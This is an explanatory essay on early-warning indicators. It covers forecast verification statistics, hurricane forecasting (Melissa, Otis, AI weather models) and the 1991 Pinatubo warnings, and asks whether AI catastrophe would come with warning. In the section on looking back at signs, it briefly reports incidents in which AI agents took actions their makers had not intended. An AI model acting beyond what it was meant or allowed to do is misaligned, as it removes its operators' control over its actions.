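# When early-warning indicators work, and whether AI risk is more like earthquakes or hurricanes

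## What a warning is and how its success is measured

An early-warning indicator is a measurement that should change before a harmful event, early enough for people to act. Weather services, volcano observatories, health agencies and financial regulators use such indicators, with very uneven results. Forecasters usually follow a hurricane for days before it reaches land, but nobody has ever predicted a major earthquake. If artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe, will people see it coming, like a hurricane, or will it arrive without warning, like an earthquake?

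Both views have supporters. The headline of *'It's a hurricane warning'* (Nickel and Miller, 2026), a Politico report on a US scramble to strengthen guardrails around powerful new AI models, presents the danger as already visible. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is much closer to the earthquake view. In this debate, a warning shot is a limited AI-caused harm or near miss that alerts people to a larger danger. The page accepts that a fairly weak AI might cause some disaster first, but argues that people would make use of the shock only if they had already begun to worry. It also argues that preparations cannot wait until a superintelligence (an AI far more able than any human) turns hostile, because by then it would be too late.

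### Four things people call a warning

Part of the disagreement is about what "warning" means. In *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities*, the US Geological Survey (USGS) distinguishes several claims that people often conflate in ordinary speech. With one addition from meteorology, these distinctions also apply to other hazards.

A long-run probability is the chance that an event of some size will strike a region within years or decades. USGS mostly derives such figures from the average rate of past earthquakes, and it puts the chance of a magnitude 6.7 earthquake in the Los Angeles area at 60% over 30 years. If the risk is constant, that comes to about 3% a year, or 0.06% in any one week. A city can base its building code on that figure, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to sleep outdoors on a particular night.

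A forecast in the strict sense names a time, a place and a size. The USGS calls this a prediction and requires all three elements, because a vague enough statement always comes true. For example, there will be a magnitude 4 earthquake somewhere in the United States in the next 30 days. People in the AI industry have started to make dated forecasts. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, cautioned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) might be able to seize control of the internet if companies did not give more time to safeguards (Veiga 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). The time window is definite enough, but "might be able to" describes an ability, not an event, and the forecast lapses if companies do give safeguards more time. So if no swarm had seized the internet by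 September 2027, that would not show that Amodei had been wrong.

Tracking begins once the event exists. Three days before landfall, a hurricane forecaster already knows there is a storm and has to predict only where it will go and how strong it will be.

Detection comes later still, after the harm has begun somewhere but before it has reached everyone. USGS uses "earthquake early warning" in this sense, for alerts that give seconds to tens of seconds of notice. These alerts are possible because an earthquake sends out fairly mild waves at around 6 km per second and much more destructive ones at about half that speed. A town 60 km from the rupture feels the mild waves after roughly 10 seconds and the destructive ones after roughly 20. California therefore has earthquake early warning even though nobody can predict an earthquake there.

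The best-known AI indicators fit none of these neatly. A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, often for a dangerous skill such as helping to make a biological weapon. A writer in Lawfare who had led such work at OpenAI says that people conceived of these tests as an "early warning system" for catastrophic abilities, and that the system has now gone off. The tests detect an ability in a finished model, but not whether, when or where somebody will use it to do harm. A positive result is therefore closer to a raised long-run probability of harm than to a forecast.

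### Hits, misses and false alarms

When a forecaster decides each day or each month whether to issue a warning, each case falls into one of four categories, depending on whether a warning was issued and whether the event occurred. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, illustrates these categories with a famous set of forecasts from 1884, in which Sergeant John Finley stated twice a day whether tornadoes would form in each of 18 regions east of the Rocky Mountains.

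| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) |
| Finley forecast none | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct rejections) |

Finley claimed that 96.6% of his forecasts were correct, and 2,708 of the 2,803 were. The same year, a critic named Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. Counting correct answers rewards someone who never predicts rare events, so forecasters work with ratios from one row or one column of the table.

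The hit rate is the share of events that a warning preceded (28 of 51 tornadoes, or 55%). The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no event followed (72 of 100, or 72%). It is easily confused with the false alarm rate, which is the share of quiet periods that had a warning (72 of 2,752, or 2.6%). Both measures count the same 72 mistakes, but the rate is much lower, so anyone selling a warning system has an obvious reason to quote it.

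Skill is how much better a forecast does than a simple baseline. If Finley had placed his 100 tornado forecasts at random, about 2 would have been hits. He got 28, so his forecasts had skill, even though never forecasting a tornado would have scored a higher percentage correct. Measured skill depends on the baseline. Because earthquakes cluster, a rule that always expects the next one near the last will beat random guessing without any insight into what causes them. The National Hurricane Center uses a stricter baseline. Its *Forecast Verification* (2026) tabulates the center's official errors back to 1970 alongside those of two simple statistical models for the same cases. The models, CLIPER5 and Decay-SHIFOR5, base their forecasts on how past storms behaved.

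The table leaves out lead time, the time between a warning and the event, but a hit is useless if it leaves no time to act. Agencies therefore set separate targets for lead time. Canada's weather service aims to warn of at least half of all tornadoes and to give at least 10 minutes' notice 60% of the time, according to the Northern Tornadoes Project's *2025 Tornado Warning Performance Assessment* (2025).

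These aims conflict because a forecaster who warns on weaker evidence will catch more events, often earlier, but will also raise more false alarms. NOAA, the parent agency of the US National Weather Service, cited this tradeoff to explain why it missed its false alarm target for tornadoes in fiscal year 2005. In *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (2025), the Commerce Department's inspector general found that the Weather Service had met its false alarm goal in 9 of the last 12 years but had consistently fallen short on hit rate and lead time. Earthquake alerts involve the same tradeoff within seconds. In a hypothetical case from Science News' *False alarms may be a necessary part of earthquake early warnings*, an alert at the first rupture could give as much as 48 seconds' notice of light shaking that might never come,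 while waiting until the size of the quake is clearer would leave 8 seconds. Changing the threshold for a warning reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better indicator.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

An event's base rate is how often it happens, before considering any indicator. Suppose an event has a base rate of 1 month in 100, and a good indicator gives an alarm before 90% of events and in only 5% of quiet months. Over 1,000 months, there would be 10 events, and the indicator would catch 9 of them. It would also give about 50 false alarms in the 990 quiet months. So about 15% of its alarms (9 of 59) would be correct.

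Matthews (2025), in *A statistical fallacy of seismic importance*, does the same calculation for breast cancer screening. About 0.5% of the women screened have cancer, and the test finds 85% of cancers but wrongly flags 10% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has a 4% chance of having cancer, though many people would guess about 85%.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability on new evidence, gives the result in one line:

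odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × (hit rate ÷ false alarm rate)

In the example, the odds of the event before the alarm are 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 18, which is 90% divided by 5%, gives odds of 18 to 99 after the alarm, or a probability of 15%. The multiplier of 18 measures the strength of the evidence, and here the alarm makes the event about fifteen times as probable as it was. But the probability after an alarm also depends heavily on how common the event is. With the same indicator, an alarm is right 67% of the time if the event strikes in 1 month out of 10, and less than 2% of the time if it strikes in 1 month out of 1,000.

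There is no record of AI catastrophes to calculate a base rate from. Two people can therefore accept the same test result and agree on how reliable the test is, yet one may put the probability of catastrophe at 15% and the other at 67%, because they started at 1% and 10%. Some of the disagreement over AI warnings probably comes from different starting estimates. More testing will narrow it only slowly, unless the tests are very good.

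Raising the hit rate in the example from 90% to 100% barely helps, since an alarm is then right only 17% of the time. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% instead brings the figure to 48%. Matthews gives a general rule: even if an indicator never misses an event, its alarms will be wrong more often than right unless its false alarm rate is below the base rate. For weekly warnings of the Los Angeles earthquake above, that would mean fewer than one false alarm in about 33 years.

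Adding a second indicator also helps, because the multipliers of separate tests multiply together. Two alarms as strong as the one in the example would raise the probability from 1% to 77%. This requires the indicators to err independently, which seems doubtful for, say, two similar tests of the same AI model.

### When a doubtful alarm is worth acting on

An alarm that is wrong 85% of the time may still be worth having if protection costs little compared with the loss it prevents. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014), a note for users of European weather forecasts, gives the standard rule. If an event with probability p would cause a loss L, the expected loss without protection is p × L. Protection costs C whether or not the event happens. So the user should act when p is greater than C/L, the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents.

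If protection costs a twentieth of the loss, it is worthwhile when the chance of the event is above 5%. After an alarm the chance is 15%, three times that threshold. In a month without an alarm it is only about 0.1%, so the user can safely skip protection. The totals below cover the 1,000 months, counting each month of protection as 1 and each unprotected event as 20.

| Policy | Total cost |
|---|---|
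| Never protect | 200 |
| Protect every month | 1,000 |
| Protect whenever the alarm sounds | about 79 |
| Protect only before real events (perfect foresight) | 10 |

This mediocre-looking alarm delivers 64% of the saving that perfect foresight would. But for somebody whose protection costs a fifth of the loss, the threshold is 20%, and following the same alarm would cost more (254) than ignoring it (200). A forecast's value therefore depends on who uses it as well as on its skill. CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, notes that a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is excellent but of little use to anyone, and that airports may be right to over-warn of fog because a missed fog is so costly.

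The rule assumes, among other things, that protection works. If a measure averts only half the damage, the threshold doubles, from 5% to 10% in the example. This matters for AI, where nobody is sure which measures would help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. The cost-loss rule does not remove this dilemma, but it shows that conclusive evidence is usually the wrong standard, because a fairly small probability is enough to justify acting when the loss is large and the protection is effective and costs little.

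False alarms can also do harm beyond the wasted precaution if people stop listening. The evidence here suggests that this happens less quickly than in the story of the boy who cried wolf. NOAA's surveys found that emergency managers and the media would tolerate more false alarms to get longer lead times and more detections. For earthquake alerts, *The limits of earthquake early warning accuracy and best alerting strategy* (2019) concludes that users who tolerate many false alerts get the best results overall.

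The rule minimises average loss, but people facing a catastrophe may care more about avoiding the worst case. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considers an event that has a 1 in 30 chance of occurring on any day, where protection costs a tenth of the loss. An alarm set to minimise the average monthly loss sounds on 8% of quiet days and catches about 47% of events. One set to limit the loss in a very bad month sounds on 23% of quiet days and catches about 75%. The gap widens as events become rarer. For extremely rare events, where forecasts also tend to lose their accuracy, a system that aims to cut the average loss must warn much less often than the events occur, while one that aims to prevent extreme losses can warn about as often as they occur. Stephenson's model assumes a long series of independent events with a constant base rate,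 which doesn't fit a catastrophe that could happen only once very well. It still seems right that a society with a greater fear of ruin should accept more false alarms.

### Signs found by looking back

All of this requires a complete table, but lists of missed warnings usually come from one column of it. One example is *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), an opinion article in the Oman Observer whose writer led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025. It recalls the intelligence reports before the September 11, 2001 attacks, the engineers who worried about cold-weather seals before the Challenger space shuttle exploded, the decline in mortgage standards before 2008, and the tsunami studies before the Fukushima meltdown. It then places these cases alongside a series of incidents in which AI agents took actions their makers had not intended.

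The history is accurate, and the article admits that signs which look unmistakable afterwards were ambiguous at the time. But every case is on the list because a disaster followed. Nobody has counted the times when engineers worried and the shuttle came home safely, or the intelligence warnings that were not followed by a disaster. In the 1,000-month example, an investigator who examined only the 10 bad months would find that the indicator had sounded before 9 of them and would think it excellent, without ever seeing its 50 false alarms. Looking back from disasters gives an estimate of the hit rate but no information about the false alarm ratio, which a person who has just heard an alarm needs to know. Some large earthquakes follow smaller ones, for example, but USGS puts the chance that any given earthquake will lead to a larger one nearby within a week at about 5%.

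Careful measurement does not prevent a subtler form of this error. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated an animal population that dies out if it ever falls below a critical size. They held all conditions constant, so nothing was pushing the population towards collapse and an indicator had nothing to detect. Even so, 266 of 1,000 runs collapsed by chance. They then applied two common indicators to the data just before each collapse, one that looks for swings that grow larger and one that looks for successive readings that grow more alike. The collapsed runs showed these trends more often than the runs as a whole, because a population that reaches the critical size by chance does so through a quick string of losses, which looks like the trend the indicators are meant to detect. A more demanding method, which fitted a model of a system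 nearing a tipping point (a threshold past which it moves by itself to a very different state), raised no false alarms in the 266 cases, though Boettiger and Hastings do not claim that it is immune.

Their preferred remedy is to run experiments on many copies of the same system, so that the copies that survive are counted too. Where that is impossible, the next best method is to define the sign and the event in advance and then record every time the sign appears. Weather services do this routinely. The Oman Observer article proposes a council of AI companies and security officials that could serve the same purpose for AI by meeting every week and writing down the most plausible dangers. After a few years, its records would include many false alarms, which researchers could count.

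## Hurricanes: following a storm that already exists

Hurricanes are the usual example of a hazard that gives warning, mainly because forecasters can reliably predict the path of a storm that already shows on satellite images. Forecasts of how strong the storm will become are less reliable, and before a storm has formed, forecasters can give only odds.

### How forecasters make a forecast

Every six hours the National Hurricane Center, which covers the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, forecasts each active storm's position and wind speed for up to five days ahead. Its staff first have to work out what the storm is doing now. Satellite images give a rough estimate of its strength, and aircraft get a better one by flying through the storm and releasing dropsondes, small instrument packages that take readings as they fall. The day before Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica, readings from an aircraft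 implied surface winds near 270 km/h and a dropsonde implied about 285, so the forecasters settled on roughly 280 (National Hurricane Center, *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 26*, 2025).

Forecasters also need measurements of the air around a storm, because that air steers it. In September 2025 two storms, Humberto and Imelda, came close enough to affect each other's paths. A government jet flew around both on the same flight, which nobody had tried before, according to Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*.

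Computer models start from these observations and use the equations that govern the atmosphere to calculate its future state step by step. Nobody knows the starting state exactly, so weather centers run the same model many times from slightly different starts, producing a set of runs called an ensemble. Forecasters can be fairly confident if the runs stay close together, but the forecast is uncertain if they spread apart. The early long-range guidance for Imelda split into two groups of paths, so the center knew that its first track was uncertain. That track turned out to be too close to the southeastern US coast.

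A large model can take so long to run that it finishes after the forecast is due. Forecasters then take the previous run and shift it to match the storm's latest position. They also average several models' forecasts, and one of these averages, HCCA, corrects each model for its past errors.

After each season, the center compares every forecast with the storm's reconstructed path and uses the results in later forecasts. The cone on a hurricane map, for example, consists of circles just large enough to contain two-thirds of the center's errors over the previous five years. In 2026 the five-day circle for the Atlantic has a radius of 370 km, and about one storm in three should end up outside it.

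### Why an extra day of notice is so hard to gain

Forecasters need ensembles because small errors grow. In the early 1960s Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, restarted a simple weather simulation with numbers from a printout, which showed three decimal places where the computer had stored six. The new run followed the old one at first, but the gap between them doubled about every four simulated days until they no longer resembled each other.

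If an error starts at size e and doubles every d days, it reaches e × 2^(t/d) after t days. A forecast remains useful until the error reaches E, the largest error its user can accept. So:

useful lead time = d × log₂(E ÷ e)

Suppose the starting error is 25 km, errors double every two days, and an evacuation planner can accept an error of 200 km. The error reaches 50 km after two days, 100 km after four and 200 km after six, so the planner gets six days of useful forecast. Halving the starting error to 12.5 km gives eight days. Twelve days would require a starting error of about 3 km, an eighth of the original. Each halving adds two days, even if it is much harder to achieve than the one before.

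Lorenz later argued that the real atmosphere is harder to predict than this. Errors in small features such as thunderstorms double much faster than errors in large ones, so better measurements eventually add almost nothing to how far ahead forecasters can predict. Meteorologists usually put the limit for predicting day-to-day weather at about two weeks.

### What the center's errors look like

*Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the center's average errors for the Atlantic. The table shows them converted to kilometres, with skill measured against the CLIPER5 baseline.

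| Lead time | Track error, 2025 | Track error, 2020–2024 | Track skill, 2025 | Wind speed error, 2025 | Wind speed error, 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 60 km | 64 km | 64% | 17 km/h | 14 km/h |
| 2 days | 99 km | 109 km | 72% | 25 km/h | 19 km/h |
| 3 days | 158 km | 166 km | 71% | 29 km/h | 20 km/h |
| 4 days | 205 km | 238 km | 71% | 32 km/h | 23 km/h |
| 5 days | 300 km | 343 km | 63% | 38 km/h | 25 km/h |

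Track errors in 2025 were 5% to 14% below the 2020–2024 average at every lead time. They were even lower in 2024, when the center set accuracy records at every lead time and its five-day error averaged about 213 km (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025, *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season*). The average five-day error rose to 300 km in 2025, but that figure is based on only 64 forecasts, so the increase isn't cause for alarm.

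The track error grew fivefold between day one and day five, doubling about every 1.7 days. Some of that growth comes from faults in the models rather than in the starting measurements, but the doubling time still gives a rough idea of how much lead time better forecasts have added. Cangialosi and Martinez put the fall in track errors at up to 75% over a few decades. A 75% fall is two halvings, or about 3.4 days of added lead time. The table is consistent with this: if the one-day error used to be four times today's, it was about 240 km, and forecasts now reach that error between day four and day five.

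Progress may not continue at that rate. In the eastern Pacific, the center's track forecasts set accuracy records in 2025 at every lead time from one to five days, but the five-year average errors there have mostly levelled off.

But the 2025 errors in wind speed forecasts were well above the five-year average, by half at day five. The main reason was rapid intensification, which the center defines as a rise in maximum winds of at least 30 knots (about 55 km/h) within 24 hours. It happened 23 times in the Atlantic that year, and these cases made up about 10% of all forecasts, an unusually high share. The simple baseline model for wind speed did even worse, with errors up to 90% above its own average. The center's five-day skill, which is measured against that baseline, rose from 32% to 46%, and 2025 was one of its best years by skill.

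Google DeepMind's announcement *WeatherNext* (2026) gives the standard explanation of why a hurricane's strength is harder to forecast than its path. Huge air currents steer the hurricane, and even a coarse global model can represent them. Its strength depends on small-scale processes around its core, which are harder to measure and, if Lorenz was right, have errors that grow faster.

### Melissa and Otis

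Two recent category 5 hurricanes show how much difference this makes. Category 5 is the top of the scale and begins at wind speeds of about 250 km/h.

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on October 28, 2025, with winds of about 295 km/h. The storm was hard to forecast because the winds steering it were weak and the models disagreed, but four days ahead the National Hurricane Center forecast a path over western Jamaica that was off by only 20 km. *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) adds that the center gave almost three days' notice of a category 5 landfall. The center had never before forecast category 5 for a storm that was still category 1.

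Otis struck near Acapulco, on Mexico's Pacific coast, on October 25, 2023, with winds of about 270 km/h (National Hurricane Center, *Hurricane Otis Discussion Number 13*, 2023). About 33 hours earlier, the National Hurricane Center (2023) had expected it to peak at 110 km/h, just short of hurricane strength. The center first forecast category 4 about nine hours before landfall (*Hurricane Otis Discussion Number 10*, 2023) and category 5 about three hours later (*Hurricane Otis Special Discussion Number 11*, 2023).

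| Storm | Time before landfall | Winds at that time | Strongest winds forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melissa | 5 days | 75 km/h | 230 km/h (category 4) |
| Melissa | almost 3 days | category 1 | category 5 |
| Otis | 33 hours | 85 km/h | 110 km/h (tropical storm) |
| Otis | 9 hours | 205 km/h | 220 km/h (category 4) |
| Otis | 6 hours | 230 km/h | 260 km/h (category 5) |

Forecasters had issued a tropical storm warning and a hurricane watch for the coast more than a day ahead of Otis. But they underestimated how bad the storm would be, which made the warning misleading. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher in Miami, said that a tropical storm forecast would prompt him to bring in light furniture and wind chimes. Mike Brennan, the center's director, made a similar point in Axios' *How Hurricane Otis shocked forecasters in a "nightmare scenario"* (2023), saying that people had been expecting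 a hurricane, but that a category 4 or 5 hurricane has very different effects.

The two cases differ most clearly in their model forecasts. For Otis, the ensemble failed to show how uncertain the forecast was. Bryan Norcross said in FOX Weather's *How did Hurricane Otis' record intensification catch advanced forecast models by surprise?* that none of the models showed a powerful storm. On the morning before landfall, according to The Eyewall's *Trying to make sense of why Otis exploded en route to Acapulco*, none of the most reliable models had Otis even becoming a hurricane. The spread of an ensemble measures uncertainty only if some of the runs include what really happens. When every run leaves out the same process, the runs agree and forecasters become confident in the wrong answer.

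Some of the guidance for Melissa did show extreme strengthening. Cangialosi and colleagues say that better regional hurricane models and the new AI ensembles gave forecasters the confidence to issue more aggressive forecasts. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) singles out DeepMind's model.

Forecasters also had more time with Melissa. The center issued its first advisory a week before the storm reached Jamaica. With Otis, it was only on its sixth advisory 33 hours before landfall and had been following the storm for little more than a day. Measurements probably mattered too. An aircraft that flew through the eye of Otis on the last afternoon found winds well above the satellite estimates, so earlier forecasts may have started from too weak a storm. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the European weather centre had similar trouble with Melissa.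 ECMWF's *Newsletter #186* reports that large errors in estimating Melissa's current strength made its short-range forecasts worse.

Forecasters still made errors in predicting rapid intensification in 2025. In June they underestimated Erick, which strengthened rapidly before hitting southern Mexico as a category 3 hurricane. In the Atlantic they expected Jerry to strengthen, and it didn't. Over 2023–2025 the center predicted a larger share of rapid intensification cases than any of the models it compared itself with, but those models don't predict it well.

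### Before there is a storm

All of the forecasts above are for storms that already exist. The center also estimates the chance that one will form, which is closer to what people usually mean by predicting a disaster. Every six hours, its forecasters give the probability, in steps of 10%, that each area of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone (a hurricane or a weaker storm of the same type) within two days and within seven.

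These forecasts are fairly well calibrated but much less specific. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the two-day probabilities for the Atlantic in 2025 were well calibrated. For example, storms formed in roughly 30% of the cases where forecasters had put the chance at 30%. The seven-day probabilities were somewhat too low, especially at the bottom of the range. Storms formed inside the areas marked on the seven-day map 81% of the time. A well-calibrated 30% is useful to a shipping company or an emergency manager, but it gives no path or wind speed and wouldn't justify evacuating a city. Even here, forecasters can usually already see a disturbance when they assign it a probability.

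Seasonal forecasts reach further ahead but are even less detailed. They rely on slow changes in the ocean, especially El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that tends to suppress Atlantic hurricanes and encourage Pacific ones. NOAA says in *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) that it predicted 2026's very strong El Niño months in advance. The Atlantic then produced 10 named storms and one hurricane, compared with averages of 14 and seven. The Pacific was more active than usual, and Hawaii suffered two disasters.

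A seasonal forecast does not predict where storms will hit, as the 2025 season shows. The Atlantic had 13 named storms and five hurricanes, four of them category 3 or stronger. Norcross notes in *Reflecting on hurricane season 2025* that those totals were only just within NOAA's ranges, so the forecast was broadly right. But the weather pattern that steers individual storms is predictable only a week or two ahead. No hurricane made landfall in the United States, but the season's storms killed 45 people in Jamaica. A seasonal forecast is therefore more like the long-run probability of an earthquake than a forecast of a hurricane's track.

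### Forecasts learned from past storms

Until recently, every leading hurricane forecast used physics equations, statistics from past storms, or both. Newer AI models use decades of past data to learn how weather develops. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026) explains that they start from the same current conditions as a physics model, but apply these learned relationships instead of solving the equations. They also run much faster, which makes very large ensembles practical.

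DeepMind trained its WeatherNext hurricane model on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 past storms. It published the results in *Nature* in August 2026. On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were about as accurate as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, for both track and wind speed. DeepMind says that extra day equals roughly a decade of normal progress. The model uses a grid of 28 km squares, which most specialists would have thought far too coarse for forecasting a hurricane's strength. DeepMind says it doesn't fully understand why this works.

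The center's figures for the 2025 Atlantic season are a good check because DeepMind's model could not have been trained on those storms. Its average track error at three days was 123 km, close to the 121 km error at two days of the European physics model, a traditional leader, so DeepMind did gain about a day. At five days the two were nearly tied (321 km and 323 km), and the center's human forecasters beat both with 312 km. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind was clearly ahead at five days too.

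Outside researchers have found much the same pattern. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau and Renard (2026) compared several AI ensembles with the European physics ensemble. The best AI ensemble, a DeepMind model, forecast location better than the physics ensemble for 90% of the 2025 storms they evaluated, though weaknesses remained in wind speed and in the spread of the runs.

DeepMind's lead over the center in predicting storm tracks widened in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, up to September 6, its five-day track errors across the Atlantic and Pacific were up to 30% smaller than the center's. On wind speed it only matched the center, and HCCA, the corrected average of several models, did best. DeepMind's forecasts also changed more from one run to the next. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii, DeepMind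 had the smallest average error of any forecast, but the center moved its predicted track more steadily in the right direction, which matters when each shift could start or cancel an evacuation.

Two weaknesses of AI models matter for warning. Some models badly underestimate strong storms. In *AIFS-TC*, Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026) found a fairly simple correction that brings the European AI model's wind forecasts up to the level of the best operational systems. Models can also be overconfident. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) reports that DeepMind's newer model has slightly smaller errors than its predecessor, but that the forecasts in its ensemble generally vary too little in wind speed and storm size. Its developers suspect that this larger model may have fitted its training storms too closely.

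DeepMind now runs 1,000 versions of each forecast instead of 50, partly to catch rare cases of rapid intensification. This should help with a storm like Melissa, where a model can produce the strengthening and more runs give a better estimate of how likely it is. It would not have helped the 2023 models forecast Otis, because more runs don't add a process that a model cannot represent.

Otis is still hard to forecast, even for methods built after the storm. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity* (2026) tests a learned method that draws on forecasters' written discussions and gives each forecast a range that should contain the true change in wind speed 90% of the time. Across storms in general, the ranges came close to that target. For Otis, they contained the true change only 70% of the time, and the largest jumps fell outside them. Thousands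 of recorded storms provide these models with plenty of data on ordinary hurricanes, but very few of those storms were like Otis. This kind of model would have even less to learn from if a hazard had no record of past cases.

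## Volcanoes: signs of rising magma

A volcano that has been quiet for centuries has no measurements from past eruptions. Volcanologists can still sometimes warn of its next eruption, because magma (molten rock underground) has to rise through kilometres of rock before it erupts, and it disturbs that rock on the way. These disturbances are precursors, meaning changes that come before an event and are causally tied to it.

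### What rising magma does to a volcano

Magma cracks the rock it pushes through, and seismometers record the cracking as small earthquakes. The magma also takes up space, so the ground above it swells, which GPS stations and satellites can measure. As the magma nears the surface, the pressure on it falls and dissolved gases escape, as they do when a can of soda is opened. One of these gases is sulfur dioxide, which scientists can measure from an aircraft.

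Each of these signs can have a harmless cause. Earthquakes near a volcano may come from an ordinary fault, or from hot water moving underground. When Pinatubo, a volcano in the Philippines, became restless in 1991, scientists worked out what they should expect to see under each explanation. Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues, in *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings*, give their reasoning, which comes down to this:

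| Cause of the unrest | Earthquakes | Sulfur dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary faults | Possibly all away from the volcano | Little or none |
| Hot water underground | All shallow | Very little, because most of the sulfur takes another form |
| Rising magma | At various depths beneath the volcano | Possibly a lot, but not always at this stage |

Earthquakes several kilometres down are evidence against hot water as the cause, but not against a fault. A lot of sulfur dioxide is evidence against both. Together, these two fairly ambiguous measurements can leave magma as the only good explanation. They are also fairly independent, since a fault that produces a harmless swarm of earthquakes doesn't normally produce sulfur dioxide as well.

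### Pinatubo, from reassurance to eruption

In July 1990 a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck about 100 km from Pinatubo. A few weeks later, Aeta people living on the volcano's slopes reported rumbling, cracks in the ground and a landslide to PHIVOLCS, the Philippine volcano institute. A team visited on August 5 and found steaming vents, but steam was usual in that area, and the team attributed the landslide to aftershocks and heavy rain. The next day the provincial governor was told in a memorandum that the phenomenon was "not related with any volcanic activity". Residents kept feeling earthquakes for weeks. Punongbayan and colleagues say only that the team reached its conclusion "rightly or wrongly". Nobody had ever monitored Pinatubo, so the team had no measurements of its normal activity for comparison.

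On April 2, 1991, steam explosions opened new vents. PHIVOLCS brought in a portable seismograph, which recorded about 500 earthquakes. The institute still couldn't tell whether the cause was hot water or magma, but on April 7 it advised everyone within 10 km of the summit to leave, and about 5,000 Aetas moved into camps. A USGS team arrived on April 23 with more equipment.

By May 7 the joint team could locate the earthquakes. One group was shallow and could have had any of the three causes. The other was 4 to 6 km down, too deep for hot water, but it was also about 5 km from the volcano, so a fault could explain it. On May 13 the scientists measured sulfur dioxide from a US Air Force helicopter and found that Pinatubo was giving off about 500 tonnes a day, though the rotor interfered a lot with the measurement. They ruled out a fault and tentatively ruled out hot water. Over the next two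 weeks emissions rose tenfold, which they took to mean that the magma was climbing. They were right to worry, but later analysis suggested that emissions may have risen partly because groundwater was boiling away and so absorbing less of the gas.

On May 19 a colleague overseas who had analysed some of the early earthquake recordings sent a fax saying that the swarm resembled many harmless ones near volcanoes and was "not very dangerous, although close watching is necessary". This was a defensible reading of the earthquakes alone. Similar swarms had continued for years at Rabaul in Papua New Guinea and Long Valley in California without an eruption, and the team at Pinatubo couldn't tell its own swarm from those. The team set the advice aside because it had the gas readings. Punongbayan and colleagues think the fax could have been disastrous without the other data, because Filipino officials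 often deferred to foreign experts.

The team relied on geology to judge how big an eruption would be, because none of these measurements showed that. Charcoal buried in old deposits suggested that Pinatubo erupted every 500 to 1,000 years and had last done so about 500 years earlier. Every past eruption the scientists could recognise had been large. They told officials that they didn't know whether or when the volcano would erupt, but that an eruption would almost certainly be serious. They based their hazard map on a worst case.

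Since they couldn't promise a specific prediction, the scientists introduced five alert levels on May 13, starting at level 2.

| Level | Signs | Stated meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low-level unrest | No eruption imminent |
| 2 | Moderate unrest, with evidence of magma | Could eventually lead to an eruption |
| 3 | Fairly high and increasing unrest | Eruption possible within 2 weeks |
| 4 | Intense unrest | Eruption possible within 24 hours |
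| 5 | Eruption in progress | Eruption in progress |

The team used the word "possible" to mean that it could no longer rule out an eruption within two weeks. Journalists and the public first thought that the volcano would erupt in exactly two weeks, and then, after a correction, that it would certainly erupt within two weeks. The scheme also guarded against a false sense of safety by requiring the scientists to wait a week before lowering the alert from level 4 to level 3. Earthquakes sometimes die down just before an eruption because the magma has no more rock to break.

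In early June the unrest grew quickly. PHIVOLCS declared level 3 on June 5 and level 4 on June 7, when it also widened the evacuation zone from 10 to 20 km. When no explosion had come after 24 hours, journalists complained that the prediction was wrong. On June 9 observers reported a pyroclastic flow (an avalanche of hot gas and rock), and PHIVOLCS raised the alert to level 5. The observers had misidentified what they saw, but the higher alert persuaded more people to leave. By then about 25,000 had left. On June 10 the US Air Force evacuated 14,500 people from Clark Air Base, and the mayor of a nearby city accused the Americans of "causing panic". Large explosions began on June 12, and the main eruption came on June 15.

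USGS's *Benefits of Volcano Monitoring Far Outweigh Costs* (1997) estimates that forecasts of Pinatubo's 1991 eruption saved between 5,000 and 20,000 lives. Punongbayan and colleagues put the eruption's death toll at 200 to 300. About 180 of those deaths occurred when roofs collapsed under ash soaked by a typhoon, a danger that the warnings had mostly described as a nuisance. Newhall's *The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo and its muddy aftermath* gives about 400 deaths from the eruption, about 500 more from measles in an evacuation camp, and 400 to 500 from later mudflows. Forecasting and evacuation cost about $56 million, including earlier research, and prevented at least $250 million in property losses. By the cost-loss rule, the property savings alone would have justified this cost if the chance of an eruption had been above roughly 22%.

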